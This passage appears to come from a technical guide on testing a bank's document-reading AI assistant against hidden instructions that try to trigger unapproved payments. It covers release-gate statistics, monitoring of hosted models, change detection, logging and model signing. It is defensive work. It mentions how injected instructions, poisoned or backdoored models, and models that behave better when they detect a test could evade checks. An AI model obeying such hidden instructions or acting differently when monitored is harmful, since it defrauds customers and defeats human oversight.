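Kaur extends the formula to any attack procedure by replacing *p*ᵤ and *p*ₛ with *q*₁, the chance that the procedure succeeds against an unsafe model, and *q*₀, the chance that it succeeds against an acceptable one. Suppose a human expert's campaign breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11, which divides the odds of elevated risk by nine. If fixed prompts succeed once in 1,000 attempts against unsafe models, and half as often against acceptable ones, about 4,400 of them would have to fail to provide as much evidence.

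A different campaign could also break 90% of unsafe models but break 85% of acceptable ones too. If it fails, the ratio is only 0.1/0.15, or 0.67. Five independent failures lower the ratio to 0.13, which is still slightly weaker evidence than one failure of the first campaign.

The bank can estimate *q*₁ with a positive control, a model known to be unsafe. For example, engineers could fine-tune a copy of the assistant to follow instructions in documents and check that the test reliably exposes it. The last version that people audited thoroughly can stand in for an acceptable model. According to Kaur, laboratories often build unsafe reference models but almost never report how often their tests expose them. A test that exposes the control might still miss the same flaw in the real model, because a model that detects a test may behave better during it than it does with customers.

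### When trials are not independent

All of these calculations assume that the trials are independent. The bank's 2,000 conversations are not, because they use variants of the same 20 hidden instructions. If one instruction fools the assistant, many of its 100 variants probably will too.

Statisticians correct for this with the design effect. If each family of related trials has *m* members and *ρ* is the correlation between the results within a family, the effective number of trials is approximately:

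*n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]

With 2,000 conversations in families of 100 and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 10.9, so the bank has the equivalent of about 183 independent trials. If the testers instead wrote 400 different instructions and tried each five times, the test would cost the same to run, but the effective number of trials would be about 1,430 at the same correlation. The bank therefore gains far more from new wordings than from new file formats or repeated uploads.

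Adaptive attacks require a different way of counting trials. An expert who sends 100 messages, each based on the previous reply, has carried out one trial. For a second trial, the bank has to start again with a different expert, or with a fresh run of the automated attacker that has no memory of the first. Kaur thinks counting each message as a trial is the most likely way for an evaluator to overstate the evidence.

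Published results often leave the unit of the failure rate unclear. In Anthropic's report on its older Claude 2 model, four of 328 test prompts produced a response worse than a standard refusal. The company sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not report how many were harmful. The failure rate per prompt is therefore about 1.2%, but outsiders cannot calculate the rate per response, which is closer to what users would experience.

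Independence also doesn't make a test representative. If the bank tests only printed invoices, no number of clean results puts an upper bound on the attack success rate for photographs of handwritten ones.

### How many trials a comparison needs

The code test for the malicious company name needs only one run, and if it fails, an engineer can look for the edit that caused the failure. In *AgentAssay*, Bhardwaj (2026) contrasts tests like this with tests of agents, which must show that an acceptable result is likely enough. Agent tests need many runs and a third verdict, "inconclusive", for when there are too few runs to decide.

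Tests of traditional code can also give inconsistent results. Bhardwaj cites research in which 2% to 16% of test failures in large software projects came from "flaky" tests, whose results change even when the code does not. Programmers treat this as a defect and try to remove it, but the variation in an agent's results is usually part of how the agent works.

Suppose the bank's reference version has an attack success rate of 2%, and the bank wants to know if the new version's rate has risen to 4%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real, known as 80% power. The test is two-sided, which means that it looks for a change in either direction. The number of independent trials needed for each version is approximately:

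(1.96 + 0.84)² × [*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*)] / (*b* − *a*)²

*a* is the old rate and *b* the new one. The value 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate, and 0.84 from the 80% power. With *a* = 0.02 and *b* = 0.04, the formula gives about 1,140 trials per version. With only 200, the bank would miss this doubling about 80% of the time.

Detecting a change in a smaller rate takes more trials. Kaur calculates that a team needs about 3,700 prompts per version to detect a fall from 1% to 0.5% with the same power, even if it tests for a change in only one direction. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, it would detect that fall only 23% of the time. If no attack succeeds on those 520 prompts, that can still be good evidence that a model's rate is below 1%, because comparing two models is harder than ruling out a high rate for one.

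False alarms accumulate over repeated releases. If the bank tests 20 unchanged versions with a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Over a year of weekly releases, it is 93%. About half of these alarms would look like improvements, so a gate that blocked only rises would wrongly block at least one of the 20 releases about 40% of the time.

The bank could lower the false-alarm rate for each test to 0.25%, which keeps the chance of any false alarm over 20 releases below 5%. But it would then need about 2,170 trials per version to keep the same power. It could also rerun the test with fresh trials after an alarm and block the release only if both tests raise an alarm. This reduces false alarms to a similar level and requires extra trials only after an alarm, but the chance of detecting a real doubling falls from 80% to 64%.

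### Paired prompts

The bank can compare the two versions more precisely with the same number of trials by giving both the same documents. Some documents are much better attacks than others, and using separate samples adds this variation to the comparison. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) at Amazon developed a paired test for checking whether a compressed or otherwise optimised model had become less accurate, and the same test works for attacks.

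Suppose the bank tests both versions on the same 1,000 documents, and the attack succeeds in 20 with the old version and 28 with the new one. If the bank treats these as separate samples, a rise at least this large would occur by chance about 12% of the time, so the result is weak evidence that the new version is worse. Now suppose the attack succeeded on both versions in 18 documents, on only the old version in two, and on only the new version in ten. Only the 12 documents where the results differed help show which version is worse. If neither is worse, each of these is like a coin toss, and the chance that the attack succeeds on only the new version in ten or more of the 12 is about 1.9%.

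Pairing can also reduce the number of trials. If the attack success rate rises from 2% to 4% and the versions disagree on 3% of documents, about 590 documents give the same 80% power that took 1,140 separate trials per version. This reduction disappears if chance alone decides which documents succeed, because the two versions will then disagree almost as often as they would on separate samples.

Kübler and colleagues recommend removing test cases on which the versions are unlikely to disagree, since running them uses resources without adding information. They cut one large benchmark almost in half while keeping most of the useful cases. This is sensible for accuracy tests, but the bank should be more careful about removing attacks, because a hidden instruction that no version has followed so far may expose a new weakness after fine-tuning.

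### Sequential tests

Testers usually look at results as they arrive and may be tempted to stop when they look bad. But the standard false-alarm rate applies when the sample size is fixed in advance. If the bank runs an ordinary test at the 5% significance level at five evenly spaced points and stops at the first alarm, the chance of a false alarm rises to about 14%.

A sequential test lets the bank stop early without this problem. Suppose a long run on the reference version has established its rate as 2%, and the bank wants to know if the new rate is 4%. The test keeps a running likelihood ratio:

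1. It starts at 1.
2. After each successful attack, it doubles, because success is twice as likely at 4% as at 2%.
3. After each failed attack, it shrinks by about 2%, because 0.96/0.98 is about 0.98.
4. The bank blocks the release if the ratio reaches 20, and allows it if the ratio falls to 0.2.

*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, compares a ratio like this to the winnings of a gambler who bets that something has changed. The game is fair if nothing has changed, so large winnings are evidence of a change. If the rate is still 2%, the chance that the ratio ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the bank looks. This follows from Ville's inequality, which *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) uses to control false alarms. The same reasoning in reverse limits the chance of releasing a version with a 4% rate to 1 in 5.

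The method goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) explains that the modern version is equivalent to Wald's test without the lower limit, at which the test accepts that nothing has changed. By Wald's approximation, the bank's test will take about 220 trials on average if the rate is still 2% and about 270 if it is 4%. A test with a fixed number of trials would need about 390 against the same known reference.

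Bhardwaj reports a larger saving. In experiments with five models and three kinds of agent task, a sequential test used 78% fewer trials than a fixed one. The tasks involved ordinary work, such as customer support, so the saving for attack tests might differ.

The testers should shuffle the documents. If the bank runs all the variants of one effective instruction first, five quick successes will take the ratio past 20 before it tries any other instruction. The testers should also use mostly different instructions so that the trials are close to independent.

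### A tolerance margin

If a gate blocks a release only when a test finds a statistically significant rise, the easiest way to pass is to run a small test. The bank should instead require evidence that the new version is not much worse.

To do this, the bank chooses a tolerance margin, the largest rise it will accept, such as two percentage points above the reference version. It then calculates a confidence interval, a range of values for the rise that are reasonably compatible with the results. The version passes if the whole interval is below two points and fails if the whole interval is above two points. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, and the bank needs more trials.

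With about 610 independent trials per version, the bank can set a limit that a version still at 2% would pass 80% of the time and a version at 4% would pass only 5% of the time. A version that has risen to 3% would pass about 30% of the time. A smaller margin would make such a pass less likely but require many more trials. The bank also has to keep the same reference version from week to week, so that small rises do not add up.

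Choosing a margin means deciding how much harm to accept, so a statistician can't choose it for the bank. A two-point margin might be reasonable for misleading summaries that customers can easily check, but it would be hard to defend for payments that nobody approved.

### An absolute block on severe failures

A release can score higher on average than the previous one and still be more dangerous. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers. An agent decides which product reviews a website should publish, and a developer edits its prompt so that it sends fewer angry reviews to a person. The agent's overall pass rate rises from 91.0% to 93.5%, but it now publishes personal data in three of the 20 test cases for this failure. The old version published none.

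Song's gate blocks this release. It runs every test case three to five times, and every run of a case involving prohibited actions must pass. Other scenarios have their own thresholds, such as 95%, so a gain in one can't compensate for a loss in another. A safety test case counts as a failure if the judge cannot reach a verdict.

The rule is strict about what the test finds, but five clean runs are weak evidence that no vulnerability exists, because an attack that works only occasionally will often fail five times in a row.

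An absolute block should apply to harm that the whole system is supposed to prevent, such as money being sent to an account the customer never approved. If the bank instead blocks every version that ever obeys a hidden instruction, it may never release one, because a good attacker will probably find an instruction that works after enough attempts.

Before blocking the release, the testers should try to reproduce the failure in case the judge or the test environment caused it. Failing to reproduce it is not enough to clear the release, because an attack that works 1% of the time has only about a one-in-three chance of succeeding at least once in 40 reruns. If the failure does not recur, someone should check the payments log, and one payment to the wrong account is enough to block the release.

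Kaur explains that one confirmed failure can outweigh many clean results because it shows that the system is capable of the harm, which no number of clean results can rule out. But a single failure may be weak evidence about the failure rate. A 1% rate would produce about five failures in 520 prompts, so seeing only one is evidence for a 0.5% rate over a 1% rate. An absolute block is therefore appropriate where a single instance of the harm is unacceptable, and comparing rates is better for everything else.

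### A gate for the bank's assistant

The bank can combine these rules. In the table, "clearly" means that the whole confidence interval is on that side of the margin.

| What the bank measures | Release if | Block if | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money sent to an account the customer never approved | No case occurs | One confirmed case occurs | A person checks the payments log |
| Payment requests caused by hidden instructions | The rise over the reference is clearly below two points | The rise is clearly above two points | Run more trials, up to a limit |
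| Ordinary invoices that the assistant handles correctly | The fall from the reference is clearly below two points | The fall is clearly above two points | Run more trials, up to a limit |

A version has to pass all three rows. Without the last row, an assistant that refused to read any invoice would pass. Both versions receive the same documents, and the bank sets the margins, the limit on trials and the confidence level before it sees the results. If the bank checks the confidence interval as results arrive, it needs a sequential interval, which remains valid at every sample size.

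If the result is still inconclusive at the limit, the bank keeps last week's weights, because a week without fine-tuning does little harm. This would be a bad default if the new version fixed a serious flaw in the one customers are using. In that case, someone should compare the risks of the two versions and record the decision.

### Whether such gates are workable

A gate that uses likelihood ratios and thousands of trials may be too slow and expensive for a team that releases every week. Bhardwaj calculates that a suite of 50 scenarios with 100 trials each requires 5,000 runs of the agent. If a complex run costs $5 to $15, one check costs $25,000 to $75,000.

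Most agents cost much less to run. Bhardwaj's own experiments took 7,605 trials and cost $227, or about three cents per trial. The 1,140 trials of the bank's assistant would cost $34 at that price and $5,700 at $5 each. The assistant reads a document and writes a short reply, so its cost is probably nearer the lower figure. The bank can also store the reference version's results and reuse them until the documents, settings or judge change.

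A team whose agent is expensive to run does not have to run every trial after every change. Song suggests running 5% to 15% of the test cases on each proposed change, including all the safety cases, and the full set before a release. Bhardwaj also compares records of what an agent did, such as which tools it called. In one experiment, this method detected 86% of changes, while pass-or-fail results detected none. An agent can change its behaviour without getting worse, so a detected change is a better reason to run more trials than to block a release.

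A release gate set without statistics is still uncertain. A team that uploads 50 hostile invoices, sees one attack succeed and releases the model has set a gate without knowing how often the gate is wrong. Much of the calculation is needed only once, when the team chooses the number of trials and the margins. After that, software can report "release", "block" or "run more trials", so engineers don't need to work through the formulas every week.

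The objection is stronger for rare, severe attacks. At a rate of one in 100,000, the bank would need about 139,000 clean prompts to halve the odds of elevated risk, which is more than it can run every week. It has to rely instead on the confirmation screen, which it can test as ordinary code.

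## Detecting changes and attacks after deployment

A release gate tests only one version of a system, on documents the testers chose. After release, a provider can change a hosted model without notice, and customers may upload documents unlike any in the test set.

The bank runs its assistant's model on its own servers, so the weights change only when the bank changes them. Suppose it also rents a second model for documents in other languages, through an application programming interface (API) that takes a prompt and returns text. The bank can't see what is running behind the API.

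### Changes that customers cannot see

In August and early September 2025, three bugs in the software that runs Claude made its answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains that one of them sent some requests for Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer prompts. This bug affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, but that rose to 16% in the worst hour after a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers. The company's evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic started to investigate because users kept complaining.

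*Claude Code regression shows the real risk is the wrapper* lists three more changes to Anthropic's programming tool in spring 2026. The default amount of reasoning fell from high to medium, a caching bug made the tool forgetful, and a system prompt edit meant to shorten replies made its code worse. None of these changes involved new weights, so a test of the bare model would probably have missed all three. InfoQ (2026) quotes a user who asked Anthropic to at least tell people when the system prompt changes.

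These incidents concerned quality, but similar changes could also affect how well a model resists hidden instructions. Ordinary service monitoring counts failed requests. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that this does not detect a changed model, because the model still returns well-formed text.

People use "monitoring" for three different activities:

- checking that the model is still the same one
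- checking that its inputs and outputs have not shifted
- looking for attacks in progress

A team that does only one of these can easily miss what the others would find. For example, an attacker can exploit a model that has not changed.

### A two-sample test

Because chance affects a model's replies, comparing two of them reveals little. A two-sample test compares two collections of replies and estimates whether they differ by more than chance would explain. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed such a test for hosted language models:

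1. Choose about 25 prompts that resemble the intended use.
2. Collect about ten replies to each prompt from a reference, either the published weights of an open model or the same API at an earlier date.
3. Collect as many replies from the API today, with the same settings.
4. Calculate a distance between the two collections.
5. Pool all the replies, split them at random into two groups, and calculate the distance again. Repeat this many times. If the real distance is larger than 95% of the random ones, conclude that the model has changed.

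The distance depends on how many positions in two replies to the same prompt contain the same token. Let *R* be the average number of matches between two reference replies, *A* the average between two API replies, and *C* the average between one of each. The distance is:

*R* + *A* − 2*C*

If the model is the same, all three averages are about equal and the distance is close to zero. If *R* is 12, *A* is 14 and *C* is 9, the distance is 8.

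With ten replies per prompt, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting a change such as compression or a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern in the text). It was much less likely to detect a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit weights.

An audit in summer 2024 covered 31 Llama endpoints from nine companies. It flagged 11 as different from both the full-precision and the 16-bit versions of Meta's published weights. One Perplexity endpoint differed from Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, an entirely different model, would have. Testing each endpoint cost less than a dollar.

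A flagged endpoint is not necessarily less accurate or less secure. On programming tasks, the distance was only moderately related to differences in accuracy. Liang co-founded Together AI, an audited company whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this tie and states that no provider saw the results before publication.

### Cheaper and more sensitive tests

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) detected model changes using the log-probabilities that some APIs return for the most likely tokens. Their method sends the letter "x", asks for one token, and repeats this several times. It then compares each token's average log-probability with the average from an earlier date. Fine-tuning usually alters all the weights, so even an unrelated prompt can reveal it. The method detected changes as small as a single training step. However, only 23%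 of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log-probabilities.

The team checked 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. To avoid false alarms, it counted a change only if the score passed a fixed minimum and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. The number of real changes among the 37 is unknown. The team asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, but two did not reply and two would not give details.

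*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method that needs only the text a model returns. It looks for prompts on which the model's two most likely first tokens are almost tied. On these prompts, the model still alternates between the two tokens when random token selection is turned off, because of rounding and small variations in the hardware. Even a tiny change in the weights can break the tie, after which the model gives the same token every time.

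The team found tied prompts on 78% of 131 endpoints. In a separate 23-day trial, it sent up to five such prompts to each of 53 endpoints, repeating each prompt three times a day. Even if the model hasn't changed, three samples from a 50/50 tie will all be the same token a quarter of the time by chance, so the team averaged over the prompts and counted only shifts that lasted at least four days. It found eight shifts, one of which was confirmed by a provider's public changelog. In that case, Together AI had redirected requests for an old Mistral model to an entirely different model.

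A dishonest provider might send only some requests to a cheaper model. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed a test for this, which requires a local copy of the advertised model's weights. It scores how surprising each reply would be if the advertised model had written it:

*z* = Σ(*s* − *H*) / √Σ*σ*²

The sums run over the tokens in the reply. *s* is the negative log-probability of the token that appeared, *H* is the average *s* that the model would produce at that point, and *σ*² is the variance of *s*. Honest providers use different settings, which tend to shift all the scores together, so the test first adjusts for that shift. It then counts the replies with *z* above 3 and raises an alarm if there are more than an honest provider's settings would produce.

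The table compares the four methods. AUC is the probability that a test gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| What the test compares | Cost | Sensitivity | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole replies | $146 a year if hourly | AUC 0.67 on mostly small changes | The tester sets the rate, such as 5% |
| Log-probabilities | $0.14 a year if hourly | AUC 0.92 on the same changes | Unknown on live endpoints |
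| Tied tokens | $2.20 a year if hourly | AUC 0.90 on a similar benchmark | Unknown on live endpoints |
| Surprising replies | Under $0.16 per audit of 200 requests, plus local computing | Detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings | At most 6.9% on 26 honest endpoints |

In the setting that Mei and colleagues studied, an adapted version of the 2024 test never detected 10% substitution. Their own test almost never detected the substitute when it was the previous release of the same model, served from its developer's platform, and the replies were long. Their test also depends on a good list of honest settings. When they left settings that discourage repetition off the list, the false-alarm rate for the developer's own endpoint rose to 27%.

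*KBF* (2026), which uses the limits of a model's knowledge as a fingerprint, detected all 155 substitutions it was tested on and raised no false alarms on 16 unchanged endpoints. With only 16 unchanged endpoints tested, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 17% (95% confidence).

None of these tests can show whether a model is secure. If the model already had a backdoor when the bank collected the reference replies, the comparison will not reveal it. A dishonest provider could also recognise an odd prompt such as "x" and send it to the original model.

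Many of the changes these tests detect will not matter to the bank. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a test for shifts in one chosen behaviour, such as toxicity. The user sets how large a shift to tolerate. The test's false-alarm rate stayed below 5% under repeated checking, and it needed hundreds of prompts to detect a shift. Every hour, the bank could run a test that needs few prompts and, after an alarm, use one like this to check whether how often the model requests payments has changed.

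### Data drift

Data drift is a change over time in the distribution of a model's inputs. Banks commonly measure it with the population stability index (PSI). To calculate the PSI for payment amounts, the bank divides the amounts into ten ranges and compares the share of payments in each range today, *a*, with the share in the reference data, *e*:

PSI = Σ(*a* − *e*) ln(*a*/*e*)

A common rule raises an alarm when the population stability index (PSI) exceeds 0.2. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on data that did not drift. PSI raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 records a day, and on an average of 1.6 days with 200. When 50 records are divided into ten ranges, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 0.18, so false alarms are almost inevitable when a team monitors many inputs. Another detector raised hardly any false alarms but missed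 nearly every real shift, including one of 20 years in people's ages.

Drift doesn't always indicate a security problem, and some attacks cause almost no drift. In December, customers buy more presents and spend more on each, but the fraud model may handle these payments well. One hostile invoice among 10,000 ordinary ones can redirect a payment while barely changing any average. A thief can also choose purchases that look like everyone else's.

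Attackers can cause drift. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) describes a malware detector trained on three months of files and tested on later months. Malware from families it had never seen grew from 1.3% to 18% of the monthly total. The detector caught 70% to 96% of this new malware, compared with 97% to 99% of malware from familiar families. A threshold meant to flag 0.1% of harmless files flagged 0.62% in one month. Yet the detector's AUC, here the chance that it ranks malware above a harmless file, never fell below 0.9986. A team that monitored only AUC would have missed both the lower detection rate for new families and the rise in false alarms.

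Drift is also a reason to update the test set, for example when customers start photographing handwritten invoices.

### Logs, alerts and planted inputs

To find an attack in progress, the bank needs a record of what its assistant did. For each conversation, the log should include the customer's request, the document, the versions of the model and system prompt, every tool call, and whether the customer approved the payment. The website, serving code and payments tool may keep separate logs, so the bank should give every conversation a number that appears in all of them. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) list scattered logs among the obstacles to monitoring and add that there is no standard way yet to identify which agent took an action.

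A rule can compare the tool call with the request and raise an alert if a customer asked only for a summary but the assistant requested a payment. This is better than an alert for every payment to a new account, which would flag most genuine first invoices. Another rule could flag any account that receives payment requests from several unrelated customers in a day, since this pattern wouldn't be visible in a single conversation.

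The bank can also track how often customers reject the confirmation screen, since a sudden rise may mean that hidden instructions are producing the requests. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to monitor for such shifts using sequential tests like the one for the release gate. Alerting staff after a transfer has gone through is too late, so the payments tool should hold suspicious payments until someone has checked them.

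A month without alerts may mean that there were no attacks or that the alerts are broken. To find out, staff can upload known hostile invoices to the live website from a test account. If the assistant ignores the hidden instruction in an invoice, it makes no tool call, so the upload does not test the alert. Staff should therefore also send 20 suspicious payment requests straight to the payments tool. If all 20 raise an alert, the bank can be 95% confident that it catches at least 86% of similar requests, but it learns nothing about other kinds. The payments tool must not move real money for the test account, and the test conversations must stay out of the fine-tuning data.

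### NIST's review of monitoring

CAISI published NIST AI 800-4, a report by Rao and colleagues, in March 2026. They held three workshops in April and May 2025 and reviewed 87 papers. The report gives the total attendance as over 250, although its figures for each workshop add up to 216. It divides monitoring into six categories, which the table applies to the bank.

| Category | A question for the bank |
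|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the assistant still read invoices correctly? |
| Operational | Is the service available and fast enough? |
| Human factors | Do customers understand what they are approving? |
| Security | Is anyone making the assistant request payments? |
| Compliance | Do the logs meet privacy law? |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the assistant serve some groups of customers badly? |

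The only obstacle the report lists specifically under security is detecting deceptive behaviour, such as a model acting differently when it is monitored. NIST's announcement of the report, *New Report*, calls methods for detecting such behaviour underexplored. Planted invoices should therefore look like ordinary uploads. The report lists other security problems, such as confusion about where to report a flaw, among the obstacles common to all six categories.

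The report doesn't resolve participants' question of whether to monitor on a schedule, in response to events, or both. One participant asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" The report is good evidence of what practitioners find difficult, but it did not test any methods, so it can't show which approach works best. Its literature review ended in June 2025, before most of the methods described above for detecting model changes appeared.

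How often the bank runs those methods hardly matters, because it can run one every hour for a few dollars a year. Frequency matters more for checks that take up people's time. If alerts flag 20 conversations a day and each takes ten minutes to review, someone will spend more than three hours a day on them.

### Privacy and access to logs

Logs detailed enough to reconstruct an attack will contain customers' invoices and letters. Anthropic found that its privacy controls made the 2025 bugs harder to investigate by limiting engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that even after names are removed, timestamps and details of an agent's activity can identify its user.

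The bank could keep records of tool calls for a year but delete documents after a month, unless an alert concerns them. Staff would then find it harder to investigate an attack they discovered after that month.

The bank can log what it sends to the rented model and what it receives, but not which version or server produced the reply. Privacy law and commitments to other customers may prevent the provider from sharing its logs. The bank has the most influence before it signs the contract, when it can ask for advance notice of changes to the model, its default settings and any system prompt the provider adds.

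### Which signals restart which tests

The earlier table of changes that restart checks is useful only when the bank knows that something has changed. Monitoring can alert the bank to unannounced changes.

| Signal | Check first | Tests to restart |
|---|---|---|
| The rented model's replies differ from the reference | Does a repeat test agree? | All attack tests and task tests |
| Customers upload a new kind of document | Is the text extraction working? | Injection tests and task tests with such documents |
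| The fraud model flags an unusual share of payments | Has fraud itself increased? | Accuracy and robustness tests on recent payments |
| A planted invoice produces a payment request | Which versions were running? | All injection tests |
| Staff confirm a real attack | Did it reach other customers? | That attack and variations, on every model in use |
| The judge scores old replies differently | Did its model or prompt change? | Judge checks against human labels, then recent gate results |

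The last signal matters because the judge may itself be a hosted model. *Who Drifted* (2026) warns that a silent update to a judge can look like a change in the product. The bank can guard against this by having the judge regularly rescore a fixed set of human-labelled replies.

*RADE* (2026) recommends testing each update on a fixed set of cases and on a fresh set that reflects shifted inputs. It also suggests measuring the share of requests for which the new version chooses a different kind of outcome, such as refusing instead of answering. If six of 500 saved documents have a different outcome, the share is 1.2%, and someone can read all six conversations to see whether the change is an improvement. The measure would miss a summary that now gives the wrong account number, because the outcome is still a summary.

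Customers will be using the changed model while the tests run, so until the bank has the results, it can turn off the payments tool for documents that go to the rented model.

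## Running code and model checks in one pipeline

A bank's checks protect customers only if the version that passes them is the one that goes live. If an engineer copies the wrong file to the server after the tests, customers get untested model weights even though every check passed. A pipeline that combines code and model checks therefore needs records that identify each file and show where it came from.

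### Signing a model

A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents. Changing a single weight changes the hash, and nobody has a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. To sign a model, the publisher lists the model's files and their hashes, then signs the list with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, recalculate the hashes and compare them with the list.

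*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common format for model signatures. One signature can cover the weights, settings and tokenizer, so an attacker cannot replace just one of them unnoticed. The signature is a separate file, so it works with any model format.

An attacker who steals a private key can sign malicious files with it. Sigstore, an open-source signing service, reduces this risk by using temporary keys. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) explains that Sigstore ties each key to the signer's online identity and records the signature in a public log. The bank can run a private copy of the service if it wants to keep its releases out of that log.

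Anyone checking a model with the commands in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* has to state whose signature they expect. Otherwise, a malicious model would pass if its creator had signed it with their own account.

A valid signature shows who released a file and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the model is safe. A developer can sign a backdoored model, knowingly or not. A signature also remains valid after someone finds a flaw, so an attacker could replace the bank's current model with an old, vulnerable one that the bank signed. The server should therefore accept only a file whose hash matches the approved release.

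### Provenance and bills of materials

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), also recommends signing other claims about a model. A provenance claim describes the process and inputs that produced the model. A property claim states a fact about the model, such as its score on a test. The signature shows who made the claim, and the user decides whether to trust that signer.

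Under the SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) specification, a provenance record should include the system that did the work, its instructions and settings, and the hashes of the inputs. For the bank's weekly fine-tuning, the inputs are the training code, last week's model and the new conversations. If the bank later finds poisoned conversations in one week's data, it can use these records to find every later model built from that week's model. The records cannot show that the conversations were clean, and an attacker who controls the training server could make it sign a false record.

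Outsiders can often check the provenance record of ordinary software by rebuilding it. In one release of the Debian operating system, more than 96% of packages produced identical files when rebuilt. Training a model twice is unlikely to produce the same weights, so OpenSSF suggests testing for "approximate" reproduction. The bank could retrain on the same data and compare accuracy and attack success rates, but a backdoor with an unknown trigger would probably not affect either measure.

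A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the components, models and datasets in a product. The two main formats are CycloneDX, from OWASP, and SPDX, from the Linux Foundation. Both began as formats for ordinary software, and *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) explains that this left gaps in their coverage of datasets and models. If researchers announce that a public dataset is poisoned, the bank can search its bills of materials for that dataset, but will find it only if the supplier declared it.

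Many suppliers don't fully document their models. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, generated bills of materials for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. The bills averaged 54 out of 100 for completeness. About 73% gave a licence, but only 39% named a dataset. Nearly all had a description, but only 211 had a meaningful one.

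Some of the gaps may come from the generator rather than the publishers. Three of the five fields in one category were empty in nearly every file, which suggests that the tool rarely looks for that information. The score also measures only whether a field has content, not whether the content is true.

| Record | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | Who released these exact files | That the model is safe |
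| Provenance record | How the signer says the model was made | That the training data were clean |
| Bill of materials | Which declared parts a product contains | That the list is complete or correct |
| Signed test result | Who reported the result, and for which version | How the model handles attacks outside the test |

### Compressed copies

A signature on the original weights does not cover a compressed copy, and many people download compressed copies made by third parties. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most downloaded model repositories in the GGUF format. None recorded the full software environment that produced the compressed file, partly because GGUF has no field for it. Different compiler settings can change how numbers round, so an outsider who repeats the compression may get a different file and be unable to tell whether anyone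 tampered with the published one.

The missing records seem to be a bigger problem than the compression itself. For four repositories that disclosed their other inputs, the team could not reproduce any of the 4-bit files it tried to match using only the published information. After the team supplied two missing settings, seven of eight files matched exactly on a common type of processor.

The bank can avoid the problem by downloading the signed original and compressing it in its own pipeline. The attack tests still have to use the compressed version, since some weights become harmful only after compression.

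### Checking the signature when the model loads

CoSAI recommends checking a signature as close as possible to the moment of use. Many companies serve models with KServe, which usually downloads the weights each time it starts a new copy of the model server. The usual security checks on a new server run before this download, so they never examine the weights. Kliukovkin (2026) reports in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* that enforcing signatures at this step is still manual, and has proposed an automatic check to the KServe community.

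Speed is not a good reason to skip the check, because calculating the hash during the download added less than 0.1% to the delivery time. Reading the files again afterwards added up to 53%. On a 40-minute download, the first method would add under three seconds and the second up to 21 minutes.

### One week of releases

Suppose the bank tests a new fine-tune with the old system prompt while also testing a new prompt with the old weights. Both pass and go live, but nobody has tested the new weights with the new prompt. To prevent this, the bank gives each release a single record that lists the hashes of the code, weights and prompt, along with the tools and settings. It tests and releases that exact combination, and changes that are ready at the same time wait in a queue.

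The times below are plausible figures for a fairly small model, not measurements.

**Monday: a new fine-tune.** The bank prepares the data on Friday and trains the model on Monday morning.

1. Filters check all 20,000 conversations, and staff spend about two hours reading a random sample of 240. A suspected poisoned conversation blocks training until someone investigates.
2. The training server fine-tunes and compresses the model, signs it, and writes the provenance record and bill of materials. This takes about three hours.
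3. A scanner reads the new file, and another program compares the architecture with last week's. Both finish within a few minutes. A new instruction, an unexplained connection or a file that the scanner can't read blocks the release.
4. The pipeline loads the model on an isolated machine and runs 2,000 attack conversations and a set of ordinary invoices. At six seconds per conversation, with 20 running at once, the attacks take ten minutes.
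5. Staff spend about an hour reading the conversations that the judge flagged. The release gate then gives its verdict: release, block or run more trials.
6. If the model passes, the pipeline signs a statement that this combination passed. The live server loads only a combination that has this statement.
7. The new version serves 5% of customers for a day before the rest receive it.

In general, the quickest checks should run first, so that an obvious failure doesn't waste an hour of someone's time. The file scan also has to come before the attack tests because those tests load the file, which could run hidden code.

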